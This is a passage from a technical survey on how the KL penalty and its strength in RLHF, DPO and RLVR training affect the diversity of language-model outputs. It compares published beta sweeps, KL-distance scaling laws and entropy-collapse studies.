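Sun and colleagues mainly propose a different way to keep outputs diverse. A small network predicts the language model's next internal state, and the policy receives a bonus for the network's prediction errors when it chooses a token other than its most likely one. The table shows the results for Gemma-2B on Reddit summaries.

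| Gemma-2B, summarization | EAD (higher is more diverse) | Embedding similarity (lower is more diverse) | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.844 | 0.538 | −0.52 |
| After RLHF | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.90 |
| After RLHF with the bonus | 0.779 | 0.672 | 0.95 |

The bonus recovered about two fifths of the EAD that RLHF had removed, but less than a fifth of the lost variety in meaning. Unlike the increase in β, it did not lower the reward. Raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.8 to 1.0 increased diversity less than the change in β did.

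### The contrary result

Sun and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues as earlier evidence that the KL penalty influences the balance between diversity and quality. It did in that study, but in the opposite direction, with higher penalties leading to lower per-input diversity. Kirk and colleagues had found that RLHF greatly reduced the diversity of summaries at β = 0.05. To test whether a stronger penalty would restore it, they trained the same model with PPO at β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 and measured diversity in the same way as before. Performance, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a reference summary, also generally fell as the penalty increased.

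The schedule allowed for 750 PPO steps, or 192,000 summaries in total. In each step, the policy generated 256 summaries and was trained on them four times. To save computation, the researchers updated only the last 20% of the layers. They present the results of the sweep as bar charts, which show the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

This result is surprising because a very large β should keep the policy close to the SFT model, which was much more diverse than the RLHF model. At the optimum, the penalty cannot exceed the gain in reward, or the SFT model would score better on the objective. If training can raise the reward by at most 2 points, for example, the optimal policy lies within 2 nats of the SFT model over an entire summary at β = 1.0, and within 40 nats at β = 0.05.

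| | Mukobi and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA-7B | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-7B |
| Training | Fine-tuning on the best of each batch | PPO | PPO |
| Penalty | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse KL |
| Values of β | 0 to 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.075 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 |
| Seeds | 5 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Outputs compared | Answers from the same dataset | Answers to the same prompt | Summaries of the same post, and of different posts |
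| Diversity at larger β | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Performance at larger β | Slightly lower reward | Lower reward | Generally lower win rate |

### Possible explanations

The choice of measure could explain why Kirk and colleagues disagree with Mukobi and colleagues, who mostly compared answers to different questions. It doesn't explain why Kirk and colleagues disagree with Sun and colleagues, because both groups sampled repeatedly from each prompt at temperature 1 and used EAD and Sentence-BERT. Both groups also used reverse KL, so the direction of the penalty doesn't explain their disagreement either.

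Differences in length probably make the result harder to explain. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO models write longer answers as β falls. If PPO behaves similarly, the summaries at low β were longer, and longer texts repeat more n-grams. EAD hardly corrects for this in short texts. For 16 summaries of 40 tokens and LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000, the expected number of distinct tokens is 634 out of 640, so the score is almost the same as the ratio of distinct to total tokens. Length should therefore have lowered the measured diversity of the low-β models, but it was higher.

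Diversity may also not change steadily as β increases. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A a probability of 45%, a slightly better answer B 5%, and each of 50 bad answers 1%. Let the rewards be 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for the rest.

| β | Effective number of answers at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Reference | 16.6 |
| 1 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.63 |
| 0.046 | 2.00 |

As β falls, the policy first drops the bad answers, which lowers diversity, and then shifts probability from A to B, which raises it a little. A stronger penalty therefore reduces diversity between β = 0.046 and β = 0.2, but the effect is small, and diversity is much higher at β = 1. This could explain the sweep only if most of the test posts followed such a pattern and even β = 1.0 was too small for diversity to recover. That is possible, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, but nothing in the study suggests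 it.

Incomplete training alone is not a good explanation. Kirk and colleagues report that PPO had converged by about step 250 in their main experiments, which used β = 0.05. Runs at other values may have taken longer, but every run started from the SFT model, so a run with a large β that stopped too soon should have stayed close to that model and kept most of its diversity.

More likely, PPO optimized the objective badly at large β, though this is still a conjecture. The implementation treats the KL penalty as part of the reward and estimates it from samples, so the estimate is noisy. The implementation also rescales the training signal in each batch to a standard size. When β is large, the policy soon has little room to improve, but the rescaling keeps the updates large, so they may be mostly noise. The paper lists a single PPO learning rate, which the researchers chose from five candidates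 because it gave the best reward, and a rate that works well at β = 0.05 may not work well at β = 1.0.

Such failures were common in other experiments from the period. Mukobi and colleagues spent months tuning PPO on LLaMA-7B. In their hyperparameter sweeps, 37% of the RLHF runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward. More recently, GX-Chen and colleagues trained models on the task of choosing 1 or 2, and nearly all of their runs also ended far from the theoretical optimum.

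Optimization trouble would explain why diversity and performance fell together. A policy that stays close to the SFT model should perform worse than a normal RLHF model but be more diverse, whereas a policy damaged by noisy updates could be worse on both counts. Comparing the KL distance from the SFT model at the end of each run would help to test this. If the distance was larger at β = 1.0 than at β = 0.05, PPO had failed to keep the policy close to the SFT model as the stronger penalty required.

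The remaining possibility is that the order arose by chance. If β had no effect, four runs would still fall in strictly descending order one time in 24. The different diversity scores don't add much confidence, because they all come from the same few models. In related experiments with OPT, an older model family, Kirk and colleagues saw little variation between RLHF seeds, but they do not say whether this applied to diversity.

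Until someone repeats the sweep with several seeds, it is reasonable to believe the theory about the optimal policy but doubt that a larger β will always restore diversity in practice. Sun and colleagues' comparison suggests that a larger β does help, but it covers a much narrower range and is no better replicated.

### Sweeps of β in DPO

Researchers have often varied β in DPO, but usually to find the best-performing setting. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compared several values for both methods. It measured chat quality with a reward model and programming ability with pass@5 on APPS, a set of coding problems.

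| | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, chat reward | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| DPO, chat reward | – | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| PPO, pass@5 | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| DPO, pass@5 | – | 12.6% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

With PPO, pass@5 was two points higher at β = 0.1 than with no penalty, but this may be because the individual attempts were better, not more varied. With DPO, pass@5 shows no trend. The results are therefore weak evidence about diversity, although even reward was higher with some penalty than with none.

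A DPO sweep that measures diversity would have to account for the effect of β on length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* used a length penalty to train models at β = 0.01 and 0.05 whose answers were as long, on average, as those of models trained without the penalty at β = 0.5. The models with the lower β still had significantly higher KL distances. Comparing the diversity of such models would show how β affects diversity when average length is the same.

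The closest existing experiment is Slocum and colleagues' test of Soft Preference Learning, in which they strengthened the entropy part of the KL penalty and left the cross-entropy part unchanged. As they strengthened the entropy part, embedding distance and disagreement between the answers rose steadily, but a language model's ratings of how much the content varied rose and then fell at the highest settings.

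They also examined the models' confidence on multiple-choice questions, where a model that has lost diversity puts too much probability on one option. Ordinary DPO made the models' probabilities less reliable as estimates of whether their answers were right. A larger entropy weight corrected this and made the probabilities more reliable than before preference training, with similar accuracy. These results show that the entropy part of the penalty can protect diversity in DPO, but they don't show how much protection remains when a larger β strengthens both parts together.

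### Other types of divergence

Developers can also change the form of the penalty. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to a family of divergences that includes forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two directions. Let u be an output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The loss for one preference pair becomes

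−log σ( β × [ f′(u_preferred) − f′(u_rejected) ] ),

where f′ depends on the divergence. It is ln u + 1 for reverse KL, which gives ordinary DPO, and −1/u for forward KL.

At β = 0.1, 90% confidence in a pair again requires a difference of 22, here between the two terms in brackets. If the preferred output keeps its original probability, the rejected output must become e^22, or about 3.6 billion, times less likely under reverse KL, but only 23 times less likely under forward KL. Under forward KL, making the preferred output more likely can add at most 1 to the difference, so the loss pushes the model much less strongly to concentrate on that output.

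Wang and colleagues report that the choice of divergence can balance alignment and diversity. Sun and colleagues summarize the outcome as a trade-off in which forward KL increases diversity but reduces alignment quality. A larger β is expected to have a similar effect, so a fair test of the divergences would have to compare models of equal quality instead of equal β.

Some of the evidence from RLVR is also hard to interpret, because the method changes two things at once. Li et al. use forward KL to preserve the model's behaviour only on questions it already answers correctly nearly every time. They identify these before training by sampling several answers to every question. Training on the harder questions concentrates on exploration. Forward KL suits this plan because it needs samples only from the reference model, and researchers can generate those once, in advance. But if such a model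 keeps more diversity than one from standard training, the reason could be the type of divergence or the use of the penalty on only some questions.

More recent results show that extra variety can lower performance. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL in mathematics training with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and reverse KL worked better. The researchers suspect that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tested both directions in a different penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from its own recent version. Forward KL made learning more stable but led to lower final performance. The penalty relative to the reference model was reverse KL throughout, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about how to preserve the reference model's diversity.

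### Why developers may choose a small β anyway

Developers usually choose β for performance, and the best value depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) varied β in PPO with reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. Overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank with the smaller reward model. Training with the larger model was more robust to this change and reached higher performance at a smaller β. This fits earlier findings that larger reward models are harder to exploit.

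The best β also depended on the test. Scores on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to judge answers, were highest at the smallest β, even though other abilities got worse. The researchers think this is because the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing harder for their scores produced answers that GPT-4 rated highly. A developer who relied on AlpacaEval alone would choose a weaker penalty than one who also tested reasoning and mathematics.

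Better reward models may encourage developers to use weaker penalties. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varied the penalty strength, β, from 0.002 to 0.1 in online DPO, a version in which the model generates new answers during training. Quality was rated by a "gold" judge, which stands in for true quality. The peak Elo rating was highest at β = 0.002, where it reached 1,122, compared with 357 at β = 0.1, although ratings did not rise with every reduction in β. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that large means the higher-rated model wins about 99% of comparisons.

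The sweep tracked quality and KL distance but not diversity. Its best β was a fifth of the smallest value that Kirk and colleagues tried, and the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think used no KL penalty. Apart from SuperHF's runs without a penalty, the experiments that varied β and measured diversity in preference-trained models have not tested penalties this weak.

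## Does the distance travelled from the reference model predict the diversity lost?

KL distance from the reference model is a poor predictor of diversity, although it predicts reward fairly well when the training method stays the same. Two policies at the same distance can differ greatly in how varied their answers are, because both moving probability to new answers and dropping old ones increase the distance. Very few studies plot diversity against KL distance, so this conclusion rests mostly on arithmetic and indirect evidence.

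### Why researchers use KL distance as a scale

KL distance applies across preference optimization methods because it depends only on the final distribution of outputs and the reference model's. β and the number of training steps are not comparable across methods, and some methods have neither setting. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the model generates n answers and the user sees only the one a reward model scores highest, with no further training.

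*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to compare methods, which is to plot expected reward or win rate against KL distance. The method that earns more reward at the same distance is considered better, because a policy close to the reference should keep most of the reference's abilities. Rafailov and colleagues made such a plot when they introduced DPO. They ran 22 training runs on a sentiment task, varied how tightly each run held the policy to the reference, and measured reward and distance every 100 steps. The KL targets for PPO ranged from 3 to 12 nats per answer. DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same distance.

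Many of these plots use the square root of the KL distance, because KL distance grows roughly with the square of a small change. Moving from a 50/50 split between two answers to 60/40 gives a KL distance of 0.020 nats. Moving from 50/50 to 70/30 is twice the shift but gives 0.082 nats, about four times as much. The square roots are 0.14 and 0.29, which are nearly proportional to the shift.

### Reward as a function of distance

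In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true quality of a policy's answers changes as the policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3-type policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

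With d as the square root of the KL distance, the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning with PPO: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. β describes how quickly the gains wear off and is not the KL coefficient, which Gao and colleagues set to zero in almost all their PPO runs.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall as the policy exploits the proxy's errors. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for PPO. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

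Within PPO, runs with different KL coefficients followed the same curve of gold reward against KL distance, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. Gold reward also peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. But PPO moved much further from the reference model than best-of-n for the same gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds distance without changing the score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a lot.

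Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, extended the PPO curve to DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same kind of preference pairs. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries at seven values of the KL coefficient. Instead of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. The PPO formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. However, a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results are stronger evidence that win rate rises and then falls with distance than that it follows this particular formula.

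Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, propose one. The best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min( ln M, K ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL distance. Their argument treats the true rewards of answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy at distance K can then gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and the value of t that makes this limit tightest gives σ√(2K). The data impose a second limit. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those, and the maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

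Under this law, travelling further from the reference is useful only if there is enough data to support it, and the useful distance grows very slowly with more data. In the simplest version of the model, where every answer is relevant to every prompt, raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases the useful distance from about 6.4 to 12.6 nats. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M over this range with Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The fit was close (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for clean labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 for noisy ones), but for the smallest reward model, ln M fitted about as well as its square root. They used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of sampled answers, and left tests with policy training to future work.

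All these curves show reward, not diversity. A policy at the peak of one could give many different good answers to a prompt or only one.

### What the distance consists of

The KL distance from the reference model is the policy's cross-entropy with the reference minus the policy's own entropy. A policy can therefore move away from the reference by favouring answers that are unlikely under the reference, which raises the cross-entropy, or by concentrating on fewer answers, which lowers the entropy. Because either change can increase the distance, the distance alone does not determine how much diversity is lost.

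| Policy | Cross-entropy (nats) | Entropy (nats) | KL distance (nats) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 2.56 |
| 25% on each answer | 1.82 | 1.39 | 0.43 | 4 |
| 29% on A, the rest shared equally | 1.74 | 1.38 | 0.36 | 3.98 |
| Everything on A | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |
| A and B exchange probabilities | 2.11 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 2.56 |
| Everything on B | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 1 |

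Spreading the probability evenly across the answers moves the policy farther from the reference model than collapsing onto A does, even though spreading raises the effective number of answers to 4 and collapsing lowers it to 1. Two policies at the same distance of 0.36 nats can have effective numbers of 3.98 and 1. Exchanging the probabilities of A and B moves the policy more than three times as far as collapsing onto A, with no loss of diversity.

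Rearranging the identity shows what else one needs to know:

entropy lost = KL distance − rise in cross-entropy,

where the rise starts from the reference's own entropy. If the policy's outputs are on average as likely under the reference as the reference's own outputs, the entropy lost equals the distance. If the policy moves towards the reference's favourite answers, the cross-entropy falls and the entropy lost is greater than the distance. This happens in the collapse onto A, which removes 0.94 nats of entropy at a distance of only 0.36.

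The policy therefore incurs the smallest KL penalty for losing all variety when it settles on the answer that is most probable under the reference model. Lambert explains that reverse KL gives a large penalty when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference puts little. Abandoning an answer carries no comparable penalty, so the penalty for collapsing onto B is more than six times that for collapsing onto A.

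Researchers could report the entropy and cross-entropy parts of the KL distance separately with almost no extra computation, because the usual estimate already requires the log-probability of each sampled output under both models. Averaging the policy's log-probabilities and reversing the sign gives the entropy, and doing the same with the reference model's gives the cross-entropy. Slocum and colleagues give the two parts separate weights in training.

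*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) proves that the RLHF optimum is also the policy closest to the reference among all policies with at least the same expected reward. It concludes that a policy can satisfy the RLHF objective while concentrating on a few high-reward answers, though whether this happens depends on the rewards and the reference. The proof shows that staying close to the reference is a different goal from preserving diversity. With equal rewards, for instance, the closest policy is the reference itself, however uneven its probabilities.

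### Distance over texts and distance over ideas

In long answers, most of the KL distance may have little to do with the variety a reader would notice. If we sort the possible outputs into types, for example by main idea, the KL distance over whole texts equals the distance between the policy's and the reference model's distributions over types, plus the average distance within types, weighted by how often the policy produces each type. A change in the mix of ideas can be a very small part of this total.

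Suppose a reference model uses the river metaphor in half its answers about time. A policy that always uses the river, but otherwise writes exactly as the reference does in its river answers, is ln 2 = 0.69 nats away, or about 0.0035 nats per token over a 200-token answer. Another policy could be 20 nats away because it changed its punctuation and sentence length, while keeping the same mix of metaphors. The second policy would look far more changed on a plot against KL distance, even though only the first lost diversity in its metaphors.

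*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) found that response length varied widely between models without a corresponding difference in estimated KL distance. Estimation error may be part of the reason, because a modest number of samples covers only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. The paper adds that the problem is worse when training uses the estimate as a penalty, since the policy may then learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

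### The case of best-of-n

Best-of-n is a useful test case because its distance has a simple formula. Rank the reference model's possible answers by reward, and let u be the share of its probability that lies below a given answer. Best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by about n × u^(n−1), because there are n chances to draw it and the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

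KL distance = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 5.91 nats, so the distance is fairly small even with a very large number of samples.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no answer has a probability above δ. With n = 16 and no answer more likely than 1 in 10,000, the formula is accurate to within 0.05 nats. It fails when the n samples often contain the same answer more than once. If there are only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true distance never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula can therefore overstate the distance for a model that has already lost much of its diversity.

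Even where the formula is accurate, a KL divergence of 1.84 nats can correspond to very different losses of diversity. If 10,000 answers have different rewards but are equally likely under the reference model, the cross-entropy cannot change. The entropy therefore falls by the full 1.84 nats, and the effective number of answers drops from 10,000 to about 1,600.

The same answers can also be sorted into two types of 5,000 each. If high and low rewards are equally common in both types, best-of-16 still picks each type half the time, and the variety of types is unchanged. If every answer of the first type scores higher than every answer of the second, the second appears only when all 16 samples belong to it, which happens on average once in 65,536 attempts. The distance over texts is 1.84 nats in both cases. The loss of variety between types depends instead on whether the reward favours one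 of them.

Best-of-n also raises reward nearly as much as possible for its distance from the reference model. In the model that Aouad and colleagues use, a policy at 1.84 nats can gain at most 1.92 standard deviations of reward, and best-of-16 gains 1.77 when it selects by the true reward. Much of the extra distance PPO travels for the same gain may therefore be unnecessary. That extra distance could reflect a loss of variety or a harmless change in style, and we cannot tell which from the KL distance alone.

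### Comparisons between trained models

A direct test would be to train several policies from the same reference model, with different methods or penalties, and plot each checkpoint's diversity against its KL distance from the reference. If all the points fell on one curve, distance would predict diversity as it predicted gold reward in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs. Published comparisons sometimes come close to this design, but they usually match the policies on something other than KL distance.

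Wang and colleagues come closest to plotting diversity against distance from the reference model. They compared reward and entropy under different divergence penalties, and found that reverse KL produced the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest. This supports the idea that how a policy moves affects its diversity, but they compared entropy with reward rather than with distance.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells et al., 2025) compared PPO with an alternative, KLQ, by training Pythia-1B on summaries and dialogue at several KL coefficients. The two algorithms reached similar rewards at similar distances from the reference model, apart from noise, but GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred KLQ's answers at every coefficient tested. This suggests that policies with about the same reward and distance can write noticeably different text, though each comparison used only 32 prompts and the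 paper did not measure diversity in these tests.

Sun and colleagues measured diversity, but they compared RLHF with and without their prediction-error bonus at equal β, not at equal distance from the reference model. If the bonus also changed that distance, some of the gain in diversity could be due to the change in distance.

In a study of RLVR, *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath (2026) compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct answers, starting both from the same checkpoint. Correct solutions were 15% less diverse in wording after GRPO than after rejection fine-tuning, and length differences did not explain the gap. Comparing the two methods at equal distance from the checkpoint would show whether GRPO reduced diversity more because it moved the model further or because it moved it in a different direction.

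*ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, July 2026) appears at first to provide that comparison. It starts from the observation that GRPO repeatedly reinforces likely answers because they turn up more often among its samples. The method divides each answer's weight by an estimate of how often that answer should appear. It also makes larger updates to tokens where the model is still uncertain, as measured by p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the sampled token.

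Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems for 580 steps with GRPO and with ReCo, both at a KL coefficient of 0.001. Token entropy fell from 0.605 nats to 0.041 with GRPO and to 0.164 with ReCo. The final KL values were on a similar scale, at 0.000032 for GRPO and 0.000013 for ReCo. They conclude that ReCo reduced the entropy collapse without causing a larger change in the policy.

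However, these KL values probably measure the change made by a single update, not the distance from the starting model. The paper does not specify which policy they refer to, but they are already above zero at step 0 and do not grow steadily over the run. If GRPO's final value were a per-token distance from the starting model, it would add up to less than 0.07 nats over the longest answer allowed in training, 2,048 tokens. That is far too small to go with a 93% fall in token entropy. The experiment therefore shows that two methods can retain very different amounts of entropy after the same number of steps, but not that they do so at the same distance from the starting model.

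The fourfold gap in token entropy also overstates the difference in diversity between the answers. On problems from three mathematics competitions, ReCo's correct solutions were 4% to 21% more diverse in wording than GRPO's. Some of the extra variety was useful, since average pass@64 across five benchmarks was 68.9% with ReCo and 65.8% with GRPO.

After GRPO, the same model's correct answers were concentrated among those to which the base model already assigned high probability. This resembles the collapse onto A in the four-answer example. If the same shift holds for all outputs, the cross-entropy falls and the policy loses more entropy than its distance from the base model suggests.

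How much diversity a small distance preserves also depends on how diverse the reference model is. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (October 2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 and the same number of updates in every run. It varied the coefficient rather than the distance itself, but a strong penalty should keep the policy near its starting point. On the PantryPlan task, the initial model scored 0.91 for diversity, and the model trained with the strongest penalty scored 0.931. That model also had a pass@8 of 82.5%, slightly better than the 79.7% from replay, a method that retrains the model on correct solutions it found earlier.

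On MathIR, the same penalty gave a diversity score of only 0.099. Replay scored lower, at 0.039, but its pass@8 was 81.6%, compared with 20.7% for the penalty. Keeping the model close to its reference preserved slightly more diversity there, but prevented the model from learning most of what it could have learned in training.

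## Does diversity fall gradually or in phases as training continues?

In most runs that researchers have tracked, diversity falls gradually, often fastest near the start. Sudden collapses also happen, but in the clearest examples the model loses skill as well as diversity. The shape of the curve depends on the measure, because the same steady change in a model can appear as a fast early drop on one measure and a late drop on another. Almost all the step-by-step evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so it applies to training on learned preferences only by analogy.

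### Losses late in a long run

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty for 20 epochs on about 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model attempted each problem eight times per epoch, and a program checked the answers. Each step covered 1,024 problems, so an epoch took about seven steps and the whole run took 140.

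They then sampled 256 answers to every problem in OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, two harder test sets. Over the last three quarters of the run, from epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Average pass@256 fell 4.5 points in the first five epochs, from 79.7% for the untrained model. It fell about three times as fast per epoch in that period as it did later. But the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which stays near its peak at first and is almost zero by the end. The first five epochs account for 49% of the total drop and, if the schedule had no warm-up and ended at zero, 48% of the summed learning rate. Much of the apparent fast start may therefore come from the schedule. *ECHO* also found that summed learning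 rate predicted collapse in preference training.

Chen and colleagues also report an extra checkpoint for a second method, W-RF, which reduces the weight of correct answers in each update to 0.3. The table averages the two test sets.

| | Untrained | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed learning rate so far | 0% | 48% | 82% | 100% |
| Standard run, pass@1 | 26.5% | 37.3% | – | 37.7% |
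| Standard run, pass@256 | 79.7% | 75.2% | – | 70.6% |
| W-RF, pass@1 | 26.5% | 36.2% | 37.5% | 38.7% |
| W-RF, pass@256 | 79.7% | 78.4% | 76.6% | 75.8% |

W-RF lost less diversity, with a third of its loss occurring by epoch 5 and about four fifths by epoch 10. The loss was a little slower at first than expected from the summed learning rate, but there was no sudden drop. Each method was run only once, so differences of a point or so between checkpoints could be noise.

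### Why further training stops helping

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to overtraining, by which they mean training on problems that can no longer improve the score of interest. A problem that the model solves with probability p contributes

1 − (1 − p)^k

to pass@k. With 256 attempts, this is already 92% when p is 1% and 99.4% when p is 2%. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, the natural estimate of p is 1/8, and the contribution is within about 10^−15 of 1. More training on that problem can make success more reliable, which raises pass@1, but it can add nothing to pass@256.

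The share of training problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight soon grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. After epoch 5, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on separate MATH problems stayed at around 72%.

Saturation explains why these updates cannot raise pass@256, but not why they lower it. A problem whose p rises from 1/8 to 0.9 contributes almost exactly 1 both before and after the change. The drop must come mainly from other problems, which the updates affect through shared weights. The problems most likely to be affected are those the model solved only by a rare route, because it now tries that route less often.

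The changes in individual problems fit this explanation. Across three held-out test sets, the untrained model solved 711 problems at least once in 256 attempts. By epoch 20, the model failed all 256 new attempts on 152 of them. The untrained model had solved 61 of these only once, so many of those losses may be due to chance. But it had solved 32 others at least five times, and for any one of those, the probability of failing all 256 new attempts without a real change is about 3%.

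Training also let the model solve some new problems, mostly early on. Of the 265 held-out problems that the untrained model never solved, the trained model solved 70 at epoch 2 but only 38 at epoch 20. It solved most of the 70 only once, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for losses. Chen and colleagues conclude that a falling pass@256 does not prove that a model learns nothing new from RLVR, because losses on other problems can hide the gains.

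To test their account, they trained separate models, each using only problems with 0, 1, 4 or 8 correct answers out of eight. Training only on unsolved problems raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on both difficult test sets, while training on problems with more correct answers could lower it by progressively larger amounts.

This result supports the overtraining account, but the experiment changed both how well the model already knew the problem and the kind of update it received. Every update makes a wrong answer less likely when all eight answers are wrong, and a right answer more likely when all eight are right. The kind of update could therefore explain the difference instead. Other researchers do attribute the fall in entropy to updates on correct answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces it mainly to tokens in answers that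 scored above average. *UloRL* (2025) narrows this to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high confidence. When the researchers left those tokens out of training, entropy rose instead of falling.

The "unsolved" group also included some problems that the model could already solve occasionally. A problem with a 99% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts still has an 87% chance of no successes in eight attempts.

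Whether diversity falls gradually or in phases, the length of training does not determine how much is lost. Chen and colleagues' own method gives the most weight to problems the model rarely solves and skips those it solves in at least four of eight attempts. After the same number of scheduled steps, the trained model's pass@256 was 78.5% on OlympiadBench and 81.1% on MinervaMath, almost the same as before training. Its pass@1 was 37.1% on both, still far above the untrained model's.

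### Gradual decline, fast starts and abrupt transitions

A fast start and an abrupt transition are easy to confuse. In a fast start, the decline is steepest at the beginning and then slows. If a policy loses 1% of its remaining entropy at every step, for example, 63% of the entropy is gone after 100 steps and 87% after 200, though nothing special happens at any step. An abrupt transition requires a period of little change followed by a rapid fall. (The optimal policy can also change rapidly when β nears the reward gap, but that is a difference between runs, not between steps of one run.)

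Some evidence suggests a gradual decline. An informal rule of thumb from early RLHF work, based on recollection rather than published curves, is that entropy falls roughly linearly over a run, sometimes slightly faster at first. In *UloRL*, entropy fell gradually in all three models under standard RLVR training. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites a finding that a higher sampling temperature during training delays entropy collapse, but entropy still declines progressively.

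Some of the evidence people cite for a smooth decline is only a pair of endpoints. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose entropy "slid steadily" from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The curve is interpolated between logged values, so the run could equally have lost most of its entropy in the first 50 steps.

Other studies describe a rapid early loss of entropy. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that entropy often dropped rapidly in preliminary RLVR runs, and that runs with premature collapse generally did worse on tests. Adding a reward for entropy helped, and the larger of two weights worked better. *R^3* (2026) cites Cui and colleagues' *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) as observing that entropy collapses early and performance stops improving soon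 afterward.

Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to the covariance between an answer's probability and its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. In a simplified model, training moves the policy along the same path as gradually lowering β, so entropy falls when likely answers score above average. This usually happens once the model gets a problem right more often than not. As almost every answer becomes correct, the advantages and the covariance shrink towards zero. Entropy therefore falls quickly at first and then levels off, even if the training settings don't change.

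### How collapse can reinforce itself

The covariance argument concerns entropy over all answers, so part of the fall in entropy comes from the model dropping wrong answers. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, examine diversity among the correct answers. A checker rewards these equally, so the objective does not favour any one of them, but training on samples still favours some over others.

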